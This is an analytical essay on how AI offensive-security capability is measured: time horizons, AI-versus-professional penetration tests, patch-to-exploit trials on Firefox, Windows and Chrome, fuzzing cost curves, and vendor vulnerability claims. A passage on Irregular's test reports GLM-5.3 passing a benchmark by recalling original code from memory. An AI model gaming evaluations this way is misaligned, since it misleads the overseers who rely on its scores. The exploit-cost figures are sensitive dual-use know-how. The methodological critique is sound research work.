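The token limit keeps the score measurable for a little longer, because AISI found that success rates without it were too high to calculate horizons. Recent models make better use of additional tokens, so the limit holds them back more than older ones. The resulting underestimate grows with the horizon, and the doubling time might be shorter if every model had as many tokens as it could use.

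Peters's work led to the formation of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, according to Peters's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. Its larger study replaced much of the guesswork with the judgement of ten professional security practitioners. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the study used 291 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50 per cent horizon of about three hours with two million tokens per task. Horizons doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a summary of a newsletter, describes the human times as estimates that the ten professionals calibrated, so they shouldn't all be read as measured times.

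GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget grew from two million to ten million tokens. agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, another summary, adds that the researchers reran only the tasks that the model had failed. If so, the model got a second chance as well as a larger budget. A second try with the original budget would add nothing if the model always fails the same tasks, but it would raise the horizon to about 8.6 hours if every try is independent and the slope is 0.6. The true effect is probably somewhere in between, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the extra tokens. The researchers could find out by also rerunning the failed tasks with two million tokens.

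Either way, the three-hour horizon describes GPT-5.3 Codex with one budget. The only comparable limit on the ten professionals' thinking was their time, which the study measures.

### Agents and professionals on the same network

People and agents can also work on the same target under similar conditions, so there is no need to convert anything into hours. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten professional testers and several AI agents look for vulnerabilities in a university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent system, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82 per cent of its reports were valid.

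Most of the professionals did better than existing agent tools such as Codex, so the software around the model made a large difference here too. The agents produced more false alarms than the people and had trouble with graphical interfaces. They were good at checking many machines systematically and could follow up several leads at once. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional tester.

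The network was live and had no prepared list of vulnerabilities, which makes the contest more realistic than a set of puzzles with known solutions. But such tests often find outdated software and weak passwords, and their results are weak evidence of who would find an unknown flaw in FFmpeg. Ten people are also too few to establish what a typical professional would achieve, and the ranking depends on how many points the organisers give each type of flaw.

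### Measured times for exploits

Vendors and researchers often report how quickly an AI system turns a flaw into a working attack, but they start timing at different points. Some start once the system has a description of the flaw or the patch that fixes it, while others include the time it takes to find the flaw.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested models on N-days, which are vulnerabilities that have been disclosed but that some users haven't yet patched. The researchers, who work for Anthropic, gave models 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, with three attempts at each. Claude Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 14 of them. The quickest took about 12 minutes, 13 took no more than 40 minutes each, and the slowest took about three hours. The model then built working exploits for eight. The first took just under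 an hour, counting the proof of concept, and all eight took roughly 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 built two exploits, and two older models built one each.

They repeated the experiment with 21 Windows patches, for which the models had no source code. Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 18, all within six hours, at a total cost of about $2,200. It also built exploits for eight, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each, while the other models built none.

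These times were measured, but for each Firefox flaw, Xiao and colleagues used the fastest successful attempt out of three at each stage. If three attempts at one flaw took two, five and nine hours, the published figure would be two hours, although the model had worked for 16. This is reasonable for someone who can run many copies at once and needs only one to succeed. It is less suitable for comparison with a single expert, unless the expert also gets three attempts and only the fastest counts.

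The models also varied in reliability. When the researchers ran the leading models 50 times on each Firefox flaw, Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept every time for seven of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so for only one. The exploits in this test targeted the JavaScript engine alone, so they didn't have to get past the full browser's defences.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a later trial on complete browsers by Epoch AI, a research institute. The trial used GLM-5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. Mozilla publishes fixes in its source code before it sends them to Firefox users, and the model could use only information that was public when each version came out. It built a working exploit for each of the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The researchers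 allowed up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest took 12. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

The $1,000 doesn't include the cost of earlier work. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. They spent about the same amount on Chrome without success. The six successes are also not fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions relied partly on another, unpublished vulnerability. Mozilla fixed that vulnerability on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. The trial is good evidence that a freely available model could do this work in two days. No human expert attempted the same six versions, so the trial doesn't show how much time the model saved.

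A smaller trial recorded human effort separately from the model's running time. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known Chrome flaws. The model produced a working exploit after eight hours, at a cost of $20.40 and with 20 minutes of human attention. Compared with an expert's working day, the running time was about the same, but the human labour was only a small fraction.

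A success rate can be counted per flaw or per attempt. David Brumley, a scientist at the security company Bugcrowd, which helped create ExploitBench, told Infosecurity Magazine that Mythos exploits a known Chrome vulnerability about half the time. His figure matches the 21 of 41 flaws on which the model took full control, with occasional human hints. In Anthropic's own runs on ExploitBench, according to Kumari, Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts, or 14 per cent. The two figures could both be accurate if the model made ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws, since it could exploit half the flaws at least once and still fail in most attempts. The lower figure is the relevant one for a time horizon, which is based on the success rate per attempt.

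Many exploitation benchmarks don't record how long people take to complete the tasks. ExploitGym tests whether a model can attack a specified vulnerability in a remote system. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent on it and GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The newer model is clearly better at these tasks, but converting the 16-point difference into hours of expert work would require timing people on them.

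### "It used to take us months"

Some comparisons rely on an expert's memory of how long similar work used to take. In *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, Dolan-Gavitt (2026) describes how the security company XBOW built a Chrome exploit that earned a $250,000 reward from Google. The work took six days in August 2026 and cost roughly $40,000 in model fees. He says a team of four would have needed around six to nine months before language models existed.

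That would cut calendar time by a factor of roughly 30 to 45. But this is a much weaker measurement than a timed trial. Only the six days come from a record. The six to nine months are a recollection about other projects, and the four people in them didn't attempt this exploit. XBOW also sells AI security testing, so it benefits from a large difference. Still, Dolan-Gavitt knows the field well, and even if his estimate were three times too high, the speed-up would be at least tenfold.

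XBOW's researchers chose the targets, gave the agents context, redirected their searches and decided which parts to combine, and the $40,000 doesn't include their hours. They had also completed an earlier exploit in two months, so the six days may partly reflect what the company had learned from it. A fairer comparison would count the human hours in both cases and include failed projects, which companies are unlikely to publish.

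Unlike the trials that began with a known flaw or a published fix, the six days included looking for the vulnerabilities:

| Trial | Starting point | Successful exploits | Time | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox engine | 18 patches | 8 | first in under 1 hour, all in about 12 | – |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | 21 patches | 8 | – | $15,700 in total |
| Ament and colleagues, Firefox | published fixes | 6 of 6 versions | fastest 12 hours, limit 48 | about $1,000 per version |
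| Kumari, Chrome | 2 known flaws | 1 | 8 hours, plus 20 minutes of human attention | $20.40 |
| Dolan-Gavitt, Chrome | source code | 1 | 6 days, with human researchers | about $40,000 |

Building an exploit can also be much harder than finding the flaw. In earlier work on Firefox, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit the flaws it found in only two cases, and that finding the flaws cost about a tenth as much as exploiting them. The time a system takes to build an exploit is therefore weak evidence of how quickly it finds vulnerabilities.

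### Days until an attack

Security companies publish another figure called "time to exploit", the number of days between a vulnerability's disclosure and its first known use in an attack. It has little to do with how long the work takes. CISO Community's *The striking collapse of the handoff window* (2026) reports a median of around −7 days in the latest annual survey by the security company Mandiant. A negative number means the attacks began before disclosure.

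This statistic counts the days from a vendor's announcement of a flaw to the first use of an exploit, so it doesn't measure how long the exploit took to write. If an attacker works on an exploit for three months and first uses it a week before the announcement, that counts as −7 days. If another attacker writes an exploit within an hour of the announcement but waits two months for a suitable victim, that counts as about 60 days. If AI reduced the first attacker's work from three months to one day, the statistic might not change. It could also fall without any improvement in skill, for example if vendors took longer to announce flaws that attackers were already using.

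The median also leaves out vulnerabilities that nobody managed to exploit or thought worth exploiting. It is useful to Mandiant's clients, who need to know how quickly to install patches.

Older figures for how long exploitation took sometimes appear beside measured model times. Xiao and colleagues mention that the WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch in 2017, and that in a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. These figures measure how long defenders had in practice. An attacker may have spent much of the 59 days on other things, so comparing that period with a model's 12 hours exaggerates the labour saved by an unknown amount.

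### Tasks that somebody has already solved

Every task with a measured human time was completed by at least one person, and estimated times normally come from someone who knows a solution. A long horizon can therefore show that an AI system could do some of the experts' work, but not that it finds bugs they would miss. Similarly, a score on CyberGym can't show that a system finds bugs that fuzzers would miss.

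How much of that work it could do depends on what the task leaves out. Suppose a program has 100 files, one of which contains a serious flaw, and an expert needs two hours to review each file. If a benchmark provides only the faulty file, the human time is two hours. An expert who starts with the whole program and reads the files in random order needs 101 hours on average. Someone looking for an unknown flaw doesn't know whether one exists, and may spend weeks on a program without finding anything. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes attackers who can put many months of costly human effort into finding a single bug.

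The system with a three-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 has a 59 per cent chance of solving the two-hour version. If the whole search counts as one task of 101 hours, its chance is less than 5 per cent. It could instead review the files separately, as a hundred two-hour tasks, and would then find the flaw about 59 per cent of the time. The horizon alone isn't enough to tell which figure is closer to the truth. That depends on whether the system can recognise the flaw from one file, and on how often it raises a false alarm about the other 99. Most timed tasks have a definite solution that proves success, such as a secret text to submit, so they don't measure how the system behaves when there is nothing to find.

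Models may also have seen the answer, or something close to it, in which case the time an expert would need is no longer a good measure of how difficult the task was for the model. The AI security company Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and had GLM-5.3 look for them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that can recall the original code can compare it with the altered version, which is far easier than recognising a flaw in unfamiliar code. An expert who had never seen the program might need a day, and the model would then be credited with a day-long task when it had done an easier one. In some of these runs, memory only supported a conclusion that the model had already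 reached, so the 80 per cent figure isn't the share of runs that would have failed without it.

Researchers could adapt the rediscovery test to compare an AI system with experts at finding vulnerabilities. After the system finds a new vulnerability, several experts who haven't seen the report would get the same version of the program and a fixed number of days to review it. The researchers would record who found the flaw and when, and would treat the experts who didn't find it as censored. If most found it within a week, the researchers would have a human time that includes the search. If none did, the system might have an advantage in discovery over experts with that much time. The experts would also list the bugs they found, and the system would need a fair chance to find those.

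## Is the AI system a better searcher or only a cheaper one?

Suppose an AI system finds twenty bugs in a program and a fuzzer finds ten for the same money. The fuzzer might never find the other ten, or it might find them all if its owner spent four times as much. A comparison at a single budget can't show which is true. Judging that requires a rough estimate of how many extra bugs a larger budget usually buys.

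### Each new bug costs more than the last

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran AFL and libFuzzer on almost 300 open-source programs for more than four processor years to measure how adding machines affects bug discovery. Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time, but each doubling added a roughly constant number of new bugs. A linear increase in bugs therefore required exponentially more machines, as did a linear increase in coverage.

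If a fuzzer finds *B* bugs with its present budget and each doubling adds *c*, then with *k* times the budget it finds

```
B + c × log2(k)
```

In Böhme and Falk's example, Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new. It then uses 100 times as many machines and finds five bugs. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so *c* is about 0.75. After Google fixes the five bugs, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find about five more.

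As with branches, the fuzzer finds the easy bugs first. If each input has a chance *p* of triggering a particular bug, the probability that the fuzzer has found it after *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which stays near zero until *n* approaches 1/*p*. If *p* is one in a million for the easiest remaining bug, one in two million for the next, one in four million for the third, and so on, the fuzzer finds about one more bug each time *n* doubles. The rule would fail if all the remaining bugs had the same *p*, because the fuzzer would then find nearly all of them with a moderate increase in the budget.

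Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by dividing the time stamps of fuzzer runs on single machines, so that six hours on one machine stood for 45 minutes on eight. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly, so finding a new bug takes more computing than they estimated. The curve also isn't always straight. On Wireshark, a network tool, going from eight machines to 64 added no coverage. On libxml2, an XML library, coverage unexpectedly began to rise faster late in the run.

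### A lower price or a different curve

If the price of a search falls to a hundredth, the same money pays for 100 times as much searching. By the formula, that adds about 6.6*c* bugs, or five if *c* is 0.75. The lower price therefore helps much less with finding new bugs than with finding the bugs that the tool already finds, which now cost a hundredth as much. The owner of the expensive tool could find as many bugs by spending more, because both tools follow the same curve.

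A discovery advantage changes the curve itself. Each doubling may add more bugs than it does for the rival, or the tool may be able to find bugs that the rival can't find at any price, such as the invoice bug in the web shop. These invented figures show how a single comparison can hide the difference:

| Budget | Fuzzer | Same curve at an eighth of the price | Steeper curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 | 13 | 7 |
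| $800 | 13 | 16 | 16 |
| $6,400 | 16 | 19 | 25 |

At $800, both rivals find 16 bugs and the fuzzer finds 13. At every budget, the fuzzer needs eight times as much money to match the cheaper rival. The steeper rival finds 25 bugs for $6,400, and the fuzzer would need about $3.3 million, or 512 times as much, to find that many. At $100, however, the steeper rival finds the fewest bugs of the three, so a tester with a small budget would dismiss it.

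Böhme and Falk measured only fuzzers, so we can't assume that an AI agent follows the same law or has the same *c*. When they asked security researchers about the result, Cornelius Aschermann, one of REDQUEEN's designers, replied that better mutations and feedback can reduce the resources needed to find a given bug by orders of magnitude. A better fuzzer can therefore change the curve too.

### Thirty-three times the computing for the same eight bugs

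*Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the fuzzer Jazzer, run at two very different budgets, with Gondar, an AI system that combines language-model agents with Jazzer. Both were tested on 54 known vulnerabilities in 22 Java projects. Each vulnerability involves a sink, such as a call that runs a system command or opens a file. The researchers count a vulnerability as "exploited" if an input makes one of Jazzer's sanitizers report it, so the term refers to a proof of concept rather than a working attack.

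Jazzer reached the vulnerable call in 26 cases and triggered eight of the vulnerabilities when it ran on three processor cores for 12 hours per harness. When it ran on 50 cores for 24 hours, about 33 times as many core-hours, it reached the call in 29 cases and again triggered eight vulnerabilities. Half of the targets reached 95 per cent of their final coverage within the first 15 minutes.

The 33-fold increase, about five doublings, added no bugs. Chance could hide a small gain, but at 95 per cent confidence *c* is below about 0.6. Even at 0.6 bugs per doubling, this setup would need more than 50 further doublings to find the 33 extra vulnerabilities needed to match Gondar's best result, which is beyond any realistic budget.

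Gondar starts with CodeQL's list of dangerous functions and finds all 8,262 calls to them. Simple checks and a language model remove calls that outside input can't reach or affect, which leaves a few hundred. For each remaining call, an exploration agent reads the code leading to it and writes a script that builds an input. A debugger shows how far the input got, and the agent tries again. Once an input reaches the call, an exploitation agent tries to turn it into one that triggers the sanitizer. Jazzer runs the whole time, mutating the agents' inputs and passing on any of its own that reach a dangerous call.

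For example, the organisers of DARPA's competition planted a back door in Jenkins, a server that developers use to build and test software. The back door opens only if a field in the web request has the same SHA-256 hash as the phrase "breakin the law". Comparison feedback gives a fuzzer only the hash, but an agent can copy the phrase from the source code. A fuzzer can also pass the check if its dictionary contains the phrase.

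Fleischer and colleagues ran Gondar with seven models. The table gives five of them, with processor time priced at Amazon's rate of about five cents per core-hour:

| System | Vulnerabilities triggered | Total cost | Cost per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazzer, 3 cores for 12 hours | 8 | $98 | $12 |
| Jazzer, 50 cores for 24 hours | 8 | $3,264 | $408 |
| Gondar with GPT-OSS-120B | 29 | $148 | $5 |
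| Gondar with GPT-5-nano | 27 | $182 | $7 |
| Gondar with GLM-5 | 35 | $392 | $11 |
| Gondar with GPT-5 | 37 | $2,429 | $66 |
| Gondar with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | $3,051 | $74 |

Team Atlanta emphasises that Gondar with GLM-5 cost less than an eighth as much as the large fuzzing run. That comparison exaggerates the saving, because the small fuzzing run found just as many bugs as the large one for $98. The bug counts are more informative. Gondar triggered 29 vulnerabilities for about $150 and 41 for about $3,000, while Jazzer stayed at eight for both amounts. Making Jazzer's search cheaper would not produce that result. On these bugs, Gondar is better at finding vulnerabilities than Jazzer as the researchers set it up.

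### How far the result extends

Fleischer and colleagues designed both Gondar and the test. The 54 vulnerabilities consist of 15 that they planted, 20 from DARPA's competition, and 19 from public records. They chose bugs that involve dangerous calls, which Gondar looks for, so its lead would probably be smaller on a random sample of Java bugs.

The fuzzer also had a weakness that someone could fix without a language model. Of the 25 vulnerable calls that Jazzer never reached in the large run, Gondar reached and triggered 21, and 17 of those required a complicated format, such as an archive, an XML document or a compiled Java class. Jazzer started with seeds from OSS-Fuzz where they existed and without seeds otherwise. Adding valid archives and class files as seeds, or using a fuzzer that builds such files from a grammar, might have been enough to get through many of the same checks. The experiment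 shows that running Jazzer for longer wouldn't have helped, but it doesn't show whether a day of an expert's work would have.

Contamination is a smaller concern for most of the models. The planted bugs and 17 of the competition's tasks were not public when those models' training data ended, and the researchers found no sign in the logs that the agents had recalled a published attack. The protection against contamination is weakest for GLM-5, whose result looks like the best value for money. Its maker hasn't disclosed when the training data ended, and released the model in February 2026, at least half a year after the competition tasks could have become available.

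Gondar's curve also has a limit, at least with these models. Every configuration failed on eleven vulnerabilities, most of which needed unusual changes to a file format, several steps in the right order, or one format nested inside another.

### Removing one part at a time

An ablation removes one part of a system and measures the effect on performance. With GPT-5, the full Gondar system reached 42 of the vulnerable calls and triggered 37 vulnerabilities. It reached only 29 calls without the exploration agent, and triggered only 18 vulnerabilities without the exploitation agent. Reaching a vulnerable call and triggering the vulnerability there are separate problems, and each agent helps mainly with one.

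Testing without the fuzzer is just as important for measuring what the model contributes. Seven of the 37 vulnerabilities were triggered by neither Jazzer alone nor the agents alone. For one of these, in Apache ZooKeeper, the agent built an archive that was almost right, and Jazzer then mutated it into one that triggered the vulnerability. With the three leading models, five minutes of fuzzing succeeded in 17 to 43 per cent of the cases where the exploitation agent had failed.

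The count of seven is imprecise because Fleischer and colleagues give one total for each configuration, and a second campaign might have moved a few bugs from one column to another. Their "agents only" list also includes attempts that started from inputs the fuzzer supplied, so agents with no fuzzer might have found fewer bugs.

The researchers also tested two simpler searches that received the exact location of each vulnerability. A version of Jazzer that steers towards a chosen line triggered 12, only four more than ordinary Jazzer. A plain agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could read the code and run inputs but had no fuzzer, triggered 16. They conclude that Gondar's success owes more to its design than to the model's raw ability.

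That conclusion is less secure because the budgets differed so much. The plain agent used $18.61 in model fees, while Gondar used about $2,950 with the same model, nearly 160 times as much. A fair test would let the plain agent keep trying until its fees matched Gondar's. Still, Gondar with GPT-OSS-120B triggered 29 vulnerabilities for about $50 in model fees without being told where they were, which suggests that its design helps a good deal.

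Giving each tool the same running time is easier than giving each the same budget. In *From Documentation to Zero-day Vulnerabilities*, Guo, Kaya and colleagues (2026) ran several fuzzers on three PDF readers for two weeks. Their own fuzzer, PDFuzzer, uses a language model to turn the readers' documentation into grammars and rules about which calls belong together. A constraint solver then turns the rules into test cases. PDFuzzer found 31 new vulnerabilities, and no other fuzzer found more than six. The two weeks don't include the work of preparing each tool. For two of the older fuzzers, people had to go through the documentation by hand. Including preparation would probably favour PDFuzzer, though its model fees would count too.

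### The same system with a weaker model

Replacing only the model shows how much of a result depends on it. In the Gondar experiment, the weakest configuration, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, triggered 26 vulnerabilities, and the strongest triggered 41. Jazzer triggered eight, so the surrounding system with a cheap model added 18, and the best model added another 15.

The stronger model also cost far more to run, so those 15 don't prove that it can find bugs a weaker one can't. For $3,051, someone could run Gondar with GLM-5 seven times. If those runs together triggered the same 41 vulnerabilities, Gemini's only advantage would be needing fewer attempts and perhaps less time. If they kept triggering the same 35, Gemini would be better than GLM-5 at finding vulnerabilities.

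A model that costs more per run can find a bug for less money if it succeeds more often, because it needs fewer runs. If a weak model costs $50 per run and finds a bug in one run out of 20, finding the bug costs $1,000 on average. If a strong model costs $500 per run and finds the same bug in four runs out of five, the average is $625.

### Showing the model where to look

In April 2026, days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the security company AISLE claimed that much smaller models could recover much of the same analysis. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Fort, describes a test using a 17-year-old buffer overflow that Mythos had found in the file-sharing code of FreeBSD, an operating system. Fort gave eight models the function containing the flaw and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the overflow. The smallest model used 3.6 billion parameters at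 a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

The prompt included the facts that the function handles data from the network and that a particular length value comes from the incoming packet. That removes most of the search, because the model no longer has to choose the function from a whole operating system or find out whether an attacker controls the length. Fort acknowledges that these were not tests of discovery in a complete codebase. He argues that a well-designed system would isolate the relevant code first, and that such systems matter more than the choice of model.

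The result also depends on which bug he chose. A second flaw, in OpenBSD's network code, appears only when two numbers are so far apart that comparing them overflows. One of eight models, GPT-OSS-120B, recovered the whole chain of reasoning. Qwen3 32B had recognised the FreeBSD flaw as critical but labelled the OpenBSD code robust. Most of the models failed on the OpenBSD flaw even when given the right function, whereas the main difficulty with the FreeBSD flaw was finding the function.

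A reader then tried the repaired FreeBSD function on one of the small models, which still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated this with six models, running each three times on the faulty code and three times on the repaired code. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. The false alarm rate is probably lower for most sound functions, because the repaired function looks unusually similar to a faulty one. GPT-OSS-120B raised no false alarms, but three runs are too few to rule out frequent errors.

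Fort argues that cheap models can make up for their weaknesses by scanning everything. Given these false alarms, that works only if something else can discard the wrong reports cheaply.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes a test that gave the models less help. None correctly identified the Mythos vulnerability when they had to search a wider piece of code. They came closer when given only the function that contained it, but none reliably named the main flaw. Semgrep says that AISLE's models succeeded because the prompt described how the vulnerability worked. Fort says the prompt gave background and did not describe the flaw, but telling the models that the length came from the packet is a strong hint. Semgrep and AISLE both sell tools for finding vulnerabilities.

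A third test suggests that small models can do more than Semgrep found if they are run again. clearbluejar's *System over model* reports a search of about 50 files with two small open models. Both seemed to miss the bug at first, but a repeat run found it. The search also produced 30 false positives. An extra stage that checked whether outside input could reach the code reduced these to five without losing the real bug.

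In the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay about this dispute, Fort called the tests with small models "toy experiments" and pointed to new vulnerabilities AISLE had found in projects such as curl and OpenSSL. Those findings are better evidence that AISLE's complete system can find bugs. But they don't show that a small model could have done the same work, because AISLE used a range of models to find them.

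A hint is fair if the system produces it and the cost includes producing it. Gondar, for example, has to find dangerous calls itself. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) describes a product that uses conventional analysis to choose where the model looks, because models alone can miss up to 90 per cent of the entry points in a web application. The clearest experiment would run the same model many times at each of four steps, giving it the whole repository, then the right file, then the right function, and finally a description of the flaw. A sharp rise in the success rate between two steps would show which part of the search the model can't yet do alone.

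### What one bug really costs

Dividing a bill by a number of bugs is simple, but the answer depends on what the bill includes. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* separates the one-time cost of fuzzing infrastructure from the cost of each run and the cost of managing each bug. For an AI system, wrong reports also take time to check:

```
(setup + runs × cost per run + reports × cost of checking one)
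/ distinct confirmed bugs
```

A vendor could honestly publish several different costs per bug for the same campaign, depending on which expenses it counts. Suppose 100 runs cost $10 each and produce 60 reports, of which 20 are distinct real bugs. The computing costs $50 per bug. If an engineer needs $50 worth of time to check each report, the total rises to $200 per bug. Adding $2,000 for setup raises it to $300, or to $210 if nine other campaigns share the setup cost.

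Fuzzers need a harness, and so do agents that use a fuzzer, but agents that only read code don't. Anyone fuzzing an OSS-Fuzz project today, with or without an agent, can use a harness that volunteers wrote years ago for free. Fleischer and colleagues leave out the cost of writing harnesses for both Gondar and Jazzer, although their five researchers spent 15 person-weeks developing the benchmark, including harnesses for the 19 vulnerabilities from public records. Since both tools used the same harnesses, including that cost would make their prices proportionally closer.

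The cost of finding a bug should include failed attempts. With GPT-5, Gondar's exploration agent spent $206 on jackson-databind, a library for reading JSON data, without reaching the vulnerable call. The exploitation agent then triggered the bug for another $57, starting from inputs that Jazzer had supplied. The reported total includes both amounts. Counting only the $57 would have made the bug seem far cheaper to find.

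The reported cost of finding a vulnerability in FFmpeg varies widely. AI Central (2026) reports that an agent from depthfirst found 21 previously unknown vulnerabilities there in June 2026 for about $1,000 in computing, or about $48 each. It puts the cost of finding the 16-year-old H.264 flaw that Anthropic found at roughly $10,000.

These figures don't show that depthfirst's search was 200 times as efficient. The first covers a whole list of bugs, while the second is given for only one, though Anthropic's money may also have paid for finding others. The flaws may also differ greatly in severity and difficulty. Both figures are second-hand and cover only computing, so they leave out the work of the engineers who designed the systems and checked the reports, and of the volunteers who maintain FFmpeg. If the volunteers took four hours to check each of the 21 reports and fix the flaw, they would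 spend 84 hours, which would cost more than $1,000 at most programmers' rates.

Average cost per vulnerability can favour the weaker tool, even when every cost is counted. In the Gondar experiment, Jazzer's small run cost $12 per vulnerability and Gondar with Gemini cost $74, but spending another $3,166 on Jazzer would have found nothing more. The cost of each additional vulnerability is a more useful measure. Switching Gondar from GPT-OSS-120B to GLM-5 added six vulnerabilities at about $41 each, and switching from GLM-5 to Gemini added six more at about $440 each. This cost rises for fuzzers too, but Gondar's rise starts from a much higher number of vulnerabilities.

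Vlcek, in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, makes a similar distinction using market prices. He argues that AI has made shallow bugs cheap to find while rare ones remain valuable, and notes that the top price for an exploit has risen from $1.5 million in 2016 to between $7 million and $9 million. Vlcek writes for AISLE, which sells a tool for finding rare bugs. The prices are also weak evidence of what discovery costs, because they are for complete attacks on phones, and phone defences have improved since 2016.

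Google probably has the best data for comparing costs, since it runs Fuzzilli and BigSleep on the same new code, but Groß declined to give a cost per bug for either. Google has done some work to make ClusterFuzz more efficient but has not done the same for BigSleep, and it hasn't tuned either system to minimize cost per bug. Any cost measured today would therefore partly reflect how much engineering each system had received, and BigSleep's could fall sharply without changing which bugs it can find.

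## What does a long list of newly found vulnerabilities prove?

Most of the public evidence about AI vulnerability discovery comes from companies that run their systems on widely used software, report what they find to the developers, and publish a list once the developers have issued fixes. Because the developers have confirmed the vulnerabilities, such a list is good evidence that the system finds real ones. It is much weaker evidence that the system is better at finding vulnerabilities than other methods, because usually nobody has searched the same code by another method with the same effort.

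### Twelve vulnerabilities in OpenSSL

On 27 January 2026, the developers of the encryption library OpenSSL released fixes for twelve vulnerabilities, all of which AISLE had reported. One was high severity, one moderate and ten low. AISLE had begun searching in August 2025 with what it calls an autonomous analyser. It also reported six problems that the developers fixed before the faulty code appeared in any release.

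The most serious flaw is a stack buffer overflow in the code that reads CMS, a standard format for signed and encrypted data. An attacker might be able to exploit it over a network without a valid key. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISLE as saying that three of the bugs dated from 1998 to 2000, and that one came from SSLeay, the older library on which OpenSSL is based. Others were much newer. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* lists the moderate flaw as affecting versions from 3.4.0 onwards, and one of the minor bugs concerns ML-DSA, a recent type of signature designed to resist quantum computers.

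AISLE's statement describes OpenSSL as "fuzzed for millions of CPU-hours". That total covers the whole library, so it doesn't show how many of those hours exercised the twelve faulty functions. Google's model-written harness had already exposed an OpenSSL bug, probably two decades old, that no existing harness could have found, however long it ran.

AISLE's short descriptions of the bugs do show which of them an ordinary fuzzer could have recognised:

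| What goes wrong | Bugs | Would a fuzzer with a sanitizer notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or memory corruption | 9 | Usually |
| Excessive memory use | 1 | If it exceeds the fuzzer's limit |
| Wrong result without a crash | 2 | No |

Fuzzing probably missed most of the twelve because no harness called the faulty code in the right way or the fuzzer never generated a suitable input, not because the oracle couldn't detect them. AISLE sent OpenSSL complete steps for reproducing each bug, so someone could run the same inputs through the old harnesses and check the coverage reports from before the fixes. This would take a few days' work and show how many of the nine had gone undetected despite real fuzzing.

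Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* describes a later find that presented a different obstacle to fuzzers. It was an out-of-bounds read in AES encryption code, written in assembly language for processors with a feature called AVX-512. The compiler doesn't add AddressSanitizer's checks to hand-written assembly, and a fuzzer on a machine without AVX-512 would never run the code. A fuzzer could therefore run for years without reporting the flaw, but changing the machine and adding a suitable check might be enough to expose it.

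AISLE's headline figure, 12 out of 12, is its share of the vulnerabilities fixed in one OpenSSL release. Calculating its precision would require knowing how many of its reports the developers rejected, and calculating its recall would require knowing how many vulnerabilities were still in the code. Some probably remained, since the April release fixed seven more, five of which AISLE had found.

It is also hard to tell how much people contributed. AI Magazine's *AISLE Researchers Identify 12 New Security Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL Using AI-Driven Discovery* quotes Fort saying that AI discovered all twelve and AISLE's researchers validated them. Validating a bug can take minutes or days, depending on how much of the case for it the system has already worked out. OpenSSL accepted AISLE's proposed fixes for five of the twelve, and its own developers did the rest of the work.

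For the moderate flaw, OpenSSL credits two AISLE researchers and a third person, Hamza of Metadust. This suggests that someone outside AISLE could find at least one of the twelve flaws, with or without AI. It doesn't contradict AISLE's claim, because two teams can find the same bug independently.

### Several searches of Firefox

Firefox is a useful second case because its developers have fuzzed it for years and know which parts they tested. Mozilla's list of bugs found with Claude Mythos Preview includes the incorrect equality check in heavily fuzzed JIT compiler code. Running the faulty line often is probably not enough to expose the bug because, as with the slice counter in FFmpeg, the error matters only for particular values. This makes it better evidence of the limits of ordinary fuzzing than a bug in code that no harness calls, though a fuzzer that compared results before and after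 compilation might still have found it.

Help Net Security reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 flaws in Firefox that earlier AI testing had missed. The length of the list from that earlier testing was therefore a poor guide to how many vulnerabilities remained.

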